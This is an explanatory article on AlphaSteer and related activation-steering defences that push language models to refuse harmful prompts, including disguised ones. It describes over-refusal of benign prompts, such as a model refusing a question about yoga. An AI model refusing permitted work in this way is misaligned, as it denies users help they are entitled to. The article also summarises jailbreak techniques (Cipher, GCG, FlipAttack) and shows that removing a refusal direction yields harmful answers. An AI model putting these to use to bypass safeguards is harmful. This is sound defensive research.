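# AlphaSteer: steering a language model to refuse harmful prompts while leaving benign prompts unchanged

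## The refusal direction and the problem of over-refusal

AlphaSteer is a method for making a language model refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while answering ordinary requests as before. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), at the National University of Singapore, the University of Science and Technology of China and Harbin Institute of Technology, introduced it in *AlphaSteer* in June 2025 and presented the paper as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The method changes the model's internal activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. It adds a "refusal direction" to the activations when a prompt is harmful, and is designed to add almost nothing when the prompt is benign. Earlier researchers had discovered the refusal direction and found that adding it also spoils answers to ordinary requests.

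### Activations, jailbreaks and steering

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, h. Each layer computes an update from the activations it receives, adds it to them and passes the sum on. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in most of the work below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Researchers usually look at the activation of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has read the whole request and is about to start its answer.

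Developers train chat models to refuse harmful prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around that training. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, put it in code, or append a string of odd-looking tokens that a search algorithm has found to work. Jailbreaks also at least partly disguise harmful requests in the model's activations. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) plotted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and found that, in the deeper layers, jailbreak prompts lie between benign prompts and plainly harmful ones.

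That suggests a defence for whoever runs the model, which is to push the activation back. Activation steering does this by adding a vector to it:

h′ = h + λr

Here r is the direction of the push, and λ, the steering strength, sets its size. Steering requires no retraining, but it does require a way to find r.

### One direction that controls refusal

The answer that most later work builds on came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 13 open chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each. Then they averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

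r = (mean of h over harmful instructions) − (mean of h over harmless instructions)

The difference-in-means method yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position after the instruction. Using a small validation set, the researchers picked the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

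To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation whatever part of it lay along r:

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ · h)

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. They did this at all layers and all tokens. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The same operation also works as a permanent edit to the weights, and in that form it got harmful answers out of Qwen 14B, an Alibaba model, on 84% of 159 test requests.

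The researchers added the refusal direction, r, at just one layer, across all tokens, and the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

### Why adding r to every prompt causes over-refusal

The yoga answer is a case of over-refusal, the refusal of a benign prompt. The formula makes over-refusal hard to avoid because the term λr is the same for a question about yoga as for a request for a bomb recipe. If λ is large enough to make the model refuse a well-disguised jailbreak, it will also make the model refuse some benign prompts that were already close to the point of refusal.

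The usual test for over-refusal is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). OR-Bench-Hard is a tougher collection of the same kind. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used both to measure how much refusal steering increases over-refusal in Qwen3.5-4B. They tried a range of strengths and chose 0.3 as the best. At that setting, refusals of benign prompts rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, a range that also covers the adapters they were proposing. People who write these benchmarks look for confusing prompts, so ordinary users would probably meet the problem less often. But refusals rose this much even at a strength chosen with some care, and Sheng and colleagues saw a far worse collapse when they added their own refusal direction, r, to every prompt.

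Steering can also be used to try to make an over-cautious model more willing to answer. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five methods for doing this on four models, each with an explicit safeguard meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests. On Llama-8B-Instruct, the safeguard seemed to work for plain harmful requests: the safety score was 0.97 before steering and between 0.87 and 0.98 afterward, depending on the method. When a jailbreak was added before the same requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36. The other three models had smaller drops, between 0.05 and 0.18, but these occurred with every method. A developer who tests only plain harmful requests can therefore easily miss the loss of safety.

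### Changing the vector, or changing when to add it

Sheng and colleagues group earlier methods for reducing over-refusal by whether they change r or λ in the steering term λr. Vector calibration refines r and applies it to every prompt, in the hope that it will affect only harmful ones. Conditional steering keeps r unchanged and sets λ to zero unless the prompt appears harmful.

The first example of calibration in *AlphaSteer* is Surgical, a method from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). It uses two vectors. The true-refusal vector is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. The false-refusal vector is computed the same way, but with pseudo-harmful prompts, like the one about Python, instead of harmful ones. The two vectors overlap heavily, and removing the raw false-refusal vector from Llama-2-7B-chat raised compliance with harmful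 prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%. The researchers therefore subtracted the part of the false-refusal vector that lay along the true-refusal vector, and removed only the remainder from the model. Compliance with harmful prompts was then 3.1%, while compliance with OR-Bench-Hard prompts rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

Surgical was designed to reduce over-refusal, not to block jailbreaks, which matters when later papers compare it with jailbreak defences. It was one of the five methods that Goyal and Daumé tested, and it lowered Llama-8B-Instruct's safety score under jailbreak from 0.55 to 0.30.

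Jailbreak Antidote, by Shen and colleagues, was designed as a defence. It pools the activations of benign and harmful prompts and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which they vary most, which serves as r. The analysis doesn't use labels for which prompts are harmful, so the method relies on harmfulness being the biggest difference in the pool. Most entries of the resulting vector are close to zero, and the researchers keep only the largest 5% or so, which they found works as well as keeping them all. They then add this sparse vector to the last token's activation for every prompt. This changes fewer entries of the activation, but benign prompts still receive the same steering vector as harmful ones.

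For conditional steering the standard example is CAST, short for conditional activation steering, from Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST needs a second vector, the condition vector c, which the researchers extracted by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless ones. While the model reads a prompt, CAST measures how closely the activation lines up with c and compares the result with a threshold:

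h′ = h + f · λr, where f is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not

A grid search picks the layer, the threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. This works well on plain harmful prompts. Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, went from refusing 19.3% of them to refusing 83.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. But steering is either fully on or off, so a benign prompt on the wrong side of the threshold is steered along r at full strength, and a jailbreak on the wrong side isn't steered at all.

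AdaSteer adjusts the strength of steering for each prompt instead of switching it on or off. Weixiang Zhao, An Zhang and Tat-Seng Chua worked on both AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) observed that the further a jailbreak's activation lies from refusal, the more steering it takes to make the model refuse, and that the relation is roughly linear. They fitted a line to this relation and used it to set the strength for each new prompt. Benign prompts can also lie far from refusal, and this rule alone would steer them most strongly. AdaSteer therefore also measures each activation along a "harmfulness direction" that separates benign prompts from harmful ones among those the model answers. The more benign a prompt appears on this measure, the larger a second term that pulls towards compliance. According to the paper's formula, this second term is also a multiple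 of the refusal direction, so AdaSteer moves every activation along one line, and the two measurements determine how far.

Zhao and colleagues compared all four methods on seven kinds of jailbreak and on two sets of safe prompts that look unsafe. Each cell below shows the percentage of jailbreak prompts the model refused, then the percentage of safe prompts it answered.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
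|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38 / 94 | 41 / 95 | 30 / 86 |
| Surgical | 76 / 82 | 40 / 95 | 79 / 90 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77 / 91 | 70 / 92 | 42 / 83 |
| CAST | 63 / 95 | 42 / 96 | 34 / 82 |
| AdaSteer | 92 / 98 | 92 / 91 | 86 / 93 |

These results come from the AdaSteer paper, which includes its own runs of the competing methods, so the gaps call for some caution, but the pattern is still informative. CAST barely changes the rejection rate on Qwen and Gemma, as one would expect if a condition vector learned from plain harmful prompts fails to detect disguised ones. Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote each do well on some models and poorly on others. AdaSteer is the most consistent defence of the four, though on Qwen it lowered compliance with safe prompts by four points. Varying the steering strength by prompt looks like the right idea. AlphaSteer does this too, but it computes the added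 vector differently, constraining it to zero on a large sample of benign activations.

### One direction or several

All of these methods assume that one direction is enough, which is disputed. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of subtracting averages to find vectors that control refusal. They searched for any vector that makes the model refuse harmless prompts when added, and answer harmful ones when removed, without the removal disturbing its answers to harmless prompts. They found many. Some form cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Others are independent, meaning that intervening on one does not affect the other, even through later layers. Being at right angles does not guarantee this. On XSTest, the new vectors also produced more refusals of harmful prompts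 than difference-in-means at any given level of over-refusal.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that both camps are partly right. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* distinguishes refusals that come from safety training from refusals in general. A single direction reliably controls safety-trained refusals, and several distinct directions work about equally well, but even five dimensions are not enough to control refusals in general reliably. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* finds separate directions for refusals based on missing knowledge and refusals based on safety. Adding either direction generally makes models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept, though the effect is strong in Llama models and weak in Gemma.

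So the single direction is sufficient for safety refusals but not unique, which is not a serious problem for a defence that only has to trigger a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) raises a bigger problem for vector calibration. It computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and finds that, although the directions differ, steering along any of them produces the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The XSTest gains of Wollschläger and colleagues show that a better vector can still help. The possible improvement is probably small, though, which favours methods that control how much of r each prompt receives.

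Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are harder to steer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) finds that the written reasoning partly counteracts steering unless the model rewrites it while the steering is on. Refusal in these models depends on the text as well as the activations, and Sheng and colleagues list such models among the cases where AlphaSteer's effect is unknown.

AlphaSteer itself stays with a single r at each layer it steers. Its recipe differs from that of Arditi and colleagues in one respect, and matches AdaSteer's: no benign prompts go into it. The authors ran 720 harmful prompts through the model, sorted them by whether the model refused or complied, and trimmed the refused group to the size of the other. Then they subtracted the means:

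r = (mean of h over refused prompts) − (mean of h over prompts the model complied with)

Both groups consist of harmful prompts, so the subtraction should cancel much of what marks a prompt as harmful and keep what marks it as one the model will refuse. This choice of groups also limits the sample size to the number of plain harmful prompts the model fails to refuse, which may be small for a well-trained model.

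## How AlphaSteer computes what to add

AlphaSteer keeps the general form of activation steering but replaces the fixed vector r with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

The steering matrix, Δ, is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each entry of the activation h. Each steered layer has its own Δ. Multiplying h by Δ gives the vector to add, which should be close to zero for benign prompts and close to r for harmful ones. The same multiplication has to produce both results, because no separate classifier decides whether a prompt is harmful.

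### Protecting benign activations

Suppose a matrix H_b holds the activations of many benign prompts, one per column. The requirement for benign prompts is then:

ΔH_b = 0

Every row of Δ must therefore be perpendicular to every benign activation in the sample. The directions perpendicular to all of these activations make up the null space of H_b (strictly, its left null space). The benign activations have no component in that space, so a matrix that acts only on null-space components maps them all to zero, however large its output is for other activations.

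The constraint comes from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025), a paper on editing facts in language models. *AlphaEdit* treats one of a layer's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. Given a key vector that encodes "the latest Olympic Game was held in", W returns a value vector that encodes "Paris". Editing means finding a change Δ such that W + Δ returns new values for a few chosen keys. Earlier methods such as MEMIT minimised the combined error on new and old facts, which gradually damaged the old facts over many edits. AlphaEdit drops the error term for old facts and instead requires ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, against 65.7% with MEMIT. Fang and colleagues credit the projection to Adam-NSCL,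 a 2021 method for continual learning.

AlphaSteer uses the same construction but replaces W with the identity matrix I, which returns every activation unchanged. Steering adds λΔ to this matrix, since h + λΔh = (I + λΔ)h.

To find the null space, AlphaSteer follows AlphaEdit and works with the product H_bH_bᵀ instead of H_b. For Llama-3.1-8B this product is 4,096 by 4,096, however many prompts go into it. It has the same null space as H_b because, for any direction u of length one,

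uᵀH_bH_bᵀu = the sum, over the benign prompts, of (u · h)²

and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero.

An eigendecomposition of the product then yields 4,096 perpendicular directions. Each comes with an eigenvalue, which equals the sum of squares above and so measures how far the benign activations extend in that direction. AlphaSteer takes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, puts them in the columns of a matrix U₀, and forms the projector

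P = U₀U₀ᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps the part that lies in those directions and removes the rest. The steering matrix is Δ = Δ̃P, where Δ̃ can be any matrix because it acts only on the part that P keeps.

Real activations almost certainly have no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,900 benign prompts, and that many activations in 4,096 dimensions will have some component in every direction. They therefore treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues, about 2,458 of them, as the null space, and the constraint becomes ΔH_b ≈ 0. The eigenvalues measure squared distance from zero, not from the average activation, so calling these the directions of least variance, as people often do, is slightly loose. A component that all benign prompts share therefore also counts as something to protect.

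Other users of the technique also approximate, but they choose the cut-off differently. Fang and colleagues count any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026), which is about training a network on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones, sets its cut-off relative to the overall size of the inputs and calls the result an "approximate null subspace". Both rules limit how much of the protected data can get through and let the number of directions vary. AlphaSteer instead fixes the number of directions at 60% of the total, which guarantees plenty of room for fitting the harmful prompts but lets the amount of benign signal that gets through vary with the model and the layer.

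### Fitting the matrix to harmful activations

The second requirement is a regression problem. Let H_m hold the activations of the harmful training prompts, and let R be a matrix with the same number of columns, every one of them equal to r. AlphaSteer chooses Δ̃ to minimise

‖Δ̃PH_m − R‖² + α‖Δ̃P‖²

The first term is the squared difference between what the matrix adds to the harmful activations and the refusal direction, r. The second term penalises large entries, and α sets the strength of this penalty. Without the penalty, the regression could rely on directions in which the harmful activations have only small components, and small chance variations in the sample would have large effects on Δ.

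Regularised least squares of this kind has an exact solution. Because P is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, the solution simplifies to

Δ = RH_mᵀP(PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse. The matrix has no ordinary inverse because P removes 40% of the directions. The pseudoinverse inverts the matrix on the remaining directions and returns zero on the others. AlphaEdit's solution has the same form, with an extra term that protects facts from earlier rounds of editing.

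Benign prompts affect the result only through P. The quantity to minimise does not include them, so the regression has no benign examples with a target of zero. If a benign activation has a component in the directions that P keeps, the fitting step does not correct for it.

### The matrix reduces to one direction and one score

The AlphaSteer paper treats Δ as a full matrix. A simplification that is not in the paper follows from its closed form, because the regression has the same target, r, for every harmful prompt. That means R = r1ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones. Substituting this into the solution gives

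Δ = rwᵀ, with w = (PH_mH_mᵀP + αP)⁺Ps

where s is the sum of the harmful activations. Every column of Δ is a multiple of r, so the matrix has rank one, and the whole method at a given layer comes down to

h′ = h + λ(w · h)r

The number w · h is a score for how harmful the activation looks, and AlphaSteer adds r in proportion to it. Nothing else about the prompt affects what AlphaSteer adds at that layer. The added vector points either in the direction of r or in the opposite direction.

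Under the classification that Sheng and colleagues apply to earlier work, this is conditional steering with a graded condition. CAST has the same form, with an on-off switch in place of w · h. Lee and colleagues base the switch on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the activation. AlphaSteer's score has no threshold and no fixed range. It doubles if the activation doubles in length, and it can be negative, in which case AlphaSteer subtracts some of r and pushes the model towards compliance. A prompt that looks a little suspicious, whether benign or a jailbreak, gets a small push towards refusal, where CAST would apply the full push or none. For a jailbreak, a small push may not be enough to make the model refuse.

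The score also gives the protection of benign prompts a precise form. Let N be the number of benign training prompts and σ the largest eigenvalue among the directions that AlphaSteer keeps. Since w lies entirely within those directions,

average of (w · h)² over the benign training prompts ≤ σ‖w‖²/N

If the null space were exact, σ and every benign score would be zero. With the lowest 60% of directions, σ can be above zero, and the guarantee weakens as σ grows. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so a few unusual prompts in the training set can still have scores well above it.

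Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, criticise AlphaSteer for having on the order of D² learnable parameters, where D is the length of the activation. They argue that this makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce, and that it ties the method to one particular way of steering. The count is right for a general matrix, but not for the one that AlphaSteer actually fits. The refusal direction, r, is already fixed before the regression, so the regression determines only w, which has about 2,458 degrees of freedom. Their own alternative is a logistic classifier that turns each activation into a strength between 0 and 1:

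strength = ρ(θ · h + b), where ρ is the sigmoid function

For an activation of 4,096 numbers, this has 4,097 parameters before principal component analysis reduces the count. So the two methods have about the same number of parameters. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) seems more accurate in describing AlphaSteer as learning "constrained scaling factors".

The complaint that the method is tied to one way of steering is weaker still, because r does not appear in the formula for w. A developer could replace r with a better vector, perhaps one found by gradient descent, and keep the same w. Overfitting remains a reasonable worry, but for a different reason. If there are fewer harmful prompts than kept directions, some w will generally give every harmful prompt a score of exactly 1, whether that w detects harmfulness or a coincidence of wording. Only the α penalty discourages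 this. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues have the same problem with their classifier, which is why they reduce the dimensions first, but they have the advantage of training it on benign examples as well as undesirable ones.

The simplification would also reduce the memory and computation AlphaSteer needs. In each steered layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it would replace a full matrix of 4,096² (about 16.8 million) entries, equal to roughly 7% of the layer's own weights, with the vectors r and w, which have 8,192 entries in total. Computing the added vector would take on the order of D operations instead of D², because it would require only one dot product and one scaled addition. The output would be the same apart from rounding error.

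### A worked example in three dimensions

In a model whose activations have only three entries, two benign training prompts could have activations (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), and two harmful ones could have (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3). In this example, α is 1.

The product H_bH_bᵀ has eigenvalues of about 13.1, 1.9 and 0. The zero belongs to the third axis, where both benign activations have no component, so this toy case has an exact null space. P keeps the third entry of an activation and deletes the other two. The harmful activations become (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3), with a sum of 5 and a sum of squares of 13, which gives

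w = (0, 0, 5/(13 + 1)) = (0, 0, 5/14)

| Prompt | Activation | Score w · h |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, in training | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Benign, in training | (1, 3, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful, in training | (1, 2, 2) | 0.71 |
| Harmful, in training | (2, 1, 3) | 1.07 |
| Benign, unfamiliar | (1, 1, 1) | 0.36 |
| Harmful, disguised | (2, 2, 0.2) | 0.07 |

AlphaSteer works as intended on the training prompts, leaving the benign activations unchanged and moving the harmful ones by roughly r. But it wrongly steers the new benign prompt more than the disguised harmful one. The new benign prompt has a component along the third axis, which neither benign training prompt had, so AlphaSteer steers it half as hard as the first harmful prompt. The disguised prompt's activation looks almost entirely benign, so AlphaSteer barely moves it.

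A larger λ does not fix this, because it multiplies every score equally. λ would have to rise tenfold to push the disguised prompt as hard as the first harmful one, and the unfamiliar benign prompt would then receive 3.6 times r. Because the score is linear, a jailbreak whose activation is halfway between those of a benign prompt and a harmful prompt has a score halfway between theirs. Zhao and colleagues found in AdaSteer that jailbreaks further from refusal need more steering. AlphaSteer is designed to add the same amount to every harmful prompt, but it will tend to add less to the well-disguised ones.

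To see the effect of the approximation in this example, suppose P keeps the two lowest of the three directions, treating the eigenvalue of 1.9 as zero. Refitting gives harmful scores of 0.77 and 1.03, both closer to the target of 1, but the benign training prompts now score −0.10 and 0.06 instead of zero. A higher null-space ratio, p, allows a closer fit to the harmful prompts but protects the benign ones less.

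Unfamiliar benign prompts matter less when the training sample better covers the prompts people really send. AlphaEdit has the same weakness. Suresh and Hariharan point out in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) that its guarantee is local to the sample of facts used to compute the null space. They repeated the 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B and confirmed that the new facts took hold, but the score for leaving neighbouring facts unchanged fell from 89.5 to 69.0. In the original paper, MEMIT reduced that score to 51.6, so the projection helps considerably but does not protect every neighbouring fact. Suresh and Hariharan also found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and got worse after about 5,000. This decline should not carry over to AlphaSteer, which fits its matrix once instead of making successive changes.

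### Data, settings and cost

To apply AlphaSteer to a model, a developer first computes r for each layer to be steered, then collects last-token activations at those layers for benign and harmful prompts. The benign set, about 14,900 prompts in the original work, is much larger because it has to represent every kind of prompt that steering should not affect, while the harmful set only has to provide examples of prompts the model should refuse.

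Sheng and colleagues steer the middle layers, with the null-space ratio, p, set to 0.6 and the regularisation, α, set to 10. The regularisation mostly shrinks w in directions where the harmful activations are small and so provide little evidence. If the squares of the harmful activations along a direction sum to 10, it halves the corresponding part of w. If they sum to 1,000, it removes only about 1%.

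Sheng and colleagues choose the steering strength, λ, separately for each model, and it is not part of the fit. A developer can therefore change λ later without recomputing anything. However, the fit does not show how strongly a model can be steered before its ordinary answers get worse.

When AlphaSteer steers several layers at once, errors can build up from one layer to the next. If a layer adds almost nothing to a benign activation, the next steered layer receives nearly what the unsteered model would have produced, and its own projector still applies. But if the first layer adds a noticeable amount, the next one receives an activation unlike those in its benign sample. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, who also fit their classifiers on unsteered activations, argue that this mismatch can correct itself, since later layers push less on an activation that earlier layers have already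 moved away from the undesired region. AlphaSteer's formula doesn't ensure this, because its later scores can rise or fall depending on how the earlier push lines up with w at the later layer.

Fitting takes about 90 seconds. Each steered layer requires an eigendecomposition and a regression with an exact solution, so no gradient descent is needed. Adding more benign prompts would hardly lengthen either step, because both use matrices whose size depends on the activation's dimension, not on the number of prompts. The extra time would go mainly to running those prompts through the model to collect their activations.

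## The authors' tests on jailbreaks and on ordinary tasks

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on three open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. They took 100 questions from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and applied seven jailbreak methods to them. For example, Cipher encodes the request, and GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. They kept attack families out of the training data to test whether the steering matrix also works on kinds of jailbreak it was not fitted to. GPT-4o classified each response as a rejection or not, and the defence success rate is the share classified as rejections.

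Four benchmarks measured usefulness. XSTest again tests for over-refusal. GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems, and MATH of harder competition problems. AlpacaEval uses general instructions and is scored by win rate, which Zhao and colleagues define in the AdaSteer paper as how often a judge prefers the steered model's answer to the original model's. A model that steering leaves unchanged therefore scores 50. The utility score is the average of the four, so it would be well below 100 even with a perfect defence.

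### Results on the three models

| Model | Defence success, unsteered | Defence success, AlphaSteer | Utility, unsteered | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that Qwen and Gemma answered from at least three-quarters to less than 3%.

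AlphaSteer's weakest result was against Cipher on Llama, where it rejected only 63% of prompts, so its rate on the other six attacks must average about 97%. Cipher was also the hardest attack to defend against on Llama in the AdaSteer paper, where the unsteered model and CAST rejected none of the Cipher prompts, Surgical 10%, Jailbreak Antidote 61% and AdaSteer 82%. A likely reason is that the last token's activation shows less sign of harm when a request is coded, so AlphaSteer steers the model less strongly toward refusal.

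Average utility hardly changed. The gain on Llama is too small to mean anything, and Qwen and Gemma lost 1.7 and 1.4 points. These are averages over four benchmarks, so the loss on any one benchmark could be larger. Qwen's loss adds up to nearly 7 points, which could have come from a single benchmark or been spread across all four.

### How far to trust the comparison with other methods

AlphaSteer beat the competing methods by a wide margin in these tests. On Gemma, the seven results average 29.9% for Jailbreak Antidote and 34.3% for Surgical, compared with 98.2% for AlphaSteer. The paper reports averages of 43.94% and 42.06% for the first two methods, which don't match its own rows. Other printed averages are off by much less. Correcting the two large errors widens AlphaSteer's lead.

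A more serious problem is that the competing methods did much better in the AdaSteer paper, which tested the same three models and also used GPT-4o as the judge.

| Measurement | Sheng and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, unsteered Llama | 48.0 | 38.1 |
| Defence, unsteered Qwen | 20.6 | 41.4 |
| Defence, unsteered Gemma | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| Defence, Jailbreak Antidote on Gemma | 29.9 | 41.6 |
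| Defence, Surgical on Gemma | 34.3 | 79.0 |
| AlpacaEval, CAST on Qwen | 26.9 | 47.9 |
| AlpacaEval, CAST on Gemma | 24.7 | 50.3 |

Even the unsteered models score differently in the two papers, so the jailbreak prompts cannot have been equally hard. That might explain gaps of about ten points, but it can't easily explain why Surgical fell from 79% to 34% on Gemma while the unsteered model fell by less than six points. It also can't explain the differences on AlpacaEval, which contains no jailbreaks. The settings chosen for each competing method probably matter a lot, so AlphaSteer's gain over the unsteered model is much better established than its lead over any particular competing method.

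AdaSteer's published results are the closest to AlphaSteer's. In its own tests, AdaSteer matched AlphaSteer's average on Llama and did somewhat worse on Qwen and Gemma. The two sets of tests used different jailbreak prompts, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence of which method is better.

### CAST and mathematics

CAST, a competing method, scored 0% on mathematics. Sheng and colleagues say this is because its condition for steering misclassifies mathematics problems as harmful prompts.

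This failure is plausible given how CAST works. Lee and colleagues drew their harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and their search for a threshold doesn't control where other kinds of harmless prompts fall. After a false alarm, CAST adds the refusal direction at every later step of the answer, so a long calculation has little chance of coming out right.

Still, a score of exactly zero looks more like the result of a badly set threshold than an unavoidable flaw in conditional steering. Canesse and colleagues later tuned the threshold on validation data, and CAST then lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than a tenth of a point. This doesn't directly contradict the 0%, because MMLU doesn't test long calculations, but it shows that CAST can leave a model's general ability almost intact, as the AlpacaEval figures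 from the AdaSteer paper also suggest. Together, these results suggest that CAST depends heavily on the examples used to set its threshold, and that if a developer leaves out a whole category of ordinary prompts, the model may fail on all of them.

### Adding the same vector to every prompt

To find out how much the steering matrix contributes, Sheng and colleagues removed it and added the refusal direction, r, to every prompt. This is the same as replacing the score w · h with 1.

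Defence success rose to nearly 100%, so r is strong enough to stop jailbreaks. But on Llama, compliance with XSTest's 250 safe prompts fell from 92.4% to 4.0%, which made the model nearly useless for anything near a sensitive topic. AlphaSteer uses the same r and keeps its average utility close to the unsteered model's, so the selectivity must come from the matrix.

The near-perfect defence figure may overstate how often the model refuses, though. In one of the paper's case studies, the model with fixed r produces nonsense. The judge's instructions offer only two labels, and nonsense fits neither, because it neither refuses the request nor helps the attacker. If GPT-4o counts such output as a rejection, the 100% includes nonsense as well as refusals. Some of the 240 unanswered XSTest prompts may also have received nonsense instead of a refusal.

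This ablation shows fixed steering at its worst. A smaller λ would presumably have stopped fewer jailbreaks and spared more of the safe prompts. The comparison shows convincingly that r needs something to control it, but not how AlphaSteer compares with fixed steering when each is used at its best strength.

The same question arises for AlphaSteer's own defence scores. On a harmful prompt, AlphaSteer is designed to add roughly λr, much as the ablation does, so it could also break the model's output. The utility benchmarks would not reveal this because they contain only benign prompts. Sheng and colleagues also used a second judge, Llama-Guard, but it classifies content as safe or unsafe, so it would count gibberish as safe.

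Canesse and colleagues provide better evidence. They scored responses with WildGuard, a classifier that labels refusals separately from unsafe content. AlphaSteer raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 31.2% to 87.7% on harmful prompts it had previously answered and close variants of them. WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 sampled responses from several models and methods. It missed 11 refusals and wrongly labeled 4 other responses as refusals. So most of AlphaSteer's refusals are probably real, at least on Llama. Developers would want to know this before deployment, because users who get gibberish can't tell whether the model is refusing or malfunctioning.

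### Steering strength and stronger attacks

Sheng and colleagues also varied the steering strength, λ, and measured the defence against FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a request by reversing its text. Defence success jumped only between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5. The added vector grows steadily with λ and is only a quarter larger at 0.5 than at 0.4 at the first steered layer, so the model seems to switch to refusing over a narrow range of λ.

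This makes λ hard to choose. A developer who sets it using easier jailbreaks could stop just below the value that a harder one requires, with no sign of the problem in the results. Raising λ as a precaution also steers benign prompts more strongly. Developers can't copy a value from one model to another, either. Canesse and colleagues settled on strengths with magnitudes of 0.15 for Gemma-3-4B and 1.3 for Mistral-7B.

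A fixed set of jailbreak prompts can also make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker can adapt. Sheng and colleagues therefore used GCG to run a white-box test, in which the attacker has access to the model's internals. The defence success rate was 57.5% for the unsteered model, 79.5% with r added to every prompt and 95.5% with AlphaSteer.

The middle figure is interesting because fixed steering had stopped almost everything in the main tests. One possible explanation is that a fixed push gives the search a constant obstacle, whereas AlphaSteer's push grows stronger the more harmful the prompt looks. But an attacker might exploit that dependence on the prompt by finding wording that keeps the score low. The test used one attack, GCG, and only 200 steps of search, and GCG was not designed to target AlphaSteer's score. AlphaSteer did not collapse under an off-the-shelf search,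 which is encouraging, but this is weak evidence about how it would fare against a patient attacker who knows how the defence works.

### Alternatives and other model sizes

The more common remedy for jailbreaks is further training on examples of refusal, which Sheng and colleagues include among their comparisons. Zhao and colleagues prefer steering to safety training because training is expensive and its success depends on the quality and diversity of the data. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of refusals may learn too little. AlphaSteer avoids the expense of training, but it also depends on its data and may protect too few benign prompts if its benign sample is narrow.

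Sheng and colleagues also tried replacing the steering matrix with a neural network. In theory, a non-linear function could push a well-disguised jailbreak as hard as an obvious one, which a linear score cannot do in general. But a network needs training by gradient descent, and the null-space constraint alone no longer guarantees zero steering on benign prompts. A matrix always maps zero to zero, but a network given only the projected activation, Ph, could return the same nonzero constant for every benign prompt unless its design prevents this. The linear version remained the main method.

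The main experiments cover only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the additional ones go down to 1 and 3 billion. Canesse and colleagues found that AlphaSteer also increases refusals of harmful prompts in a larger model, Meta's Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total. Those refusals rose from 18.0% to 79.7%, the best result of the four steering methods they tried, although the model also refused about a quarter of the benign prompts in the same test. On the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 40.1% to 92.5%.

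A bigger gap, which Sheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tests don't cover models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models produce a long text between the prompt and the answer, and a score fitted to the prompt's last token may not stay reliable throughout that text.

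## Whether benign prompts really stay untouched

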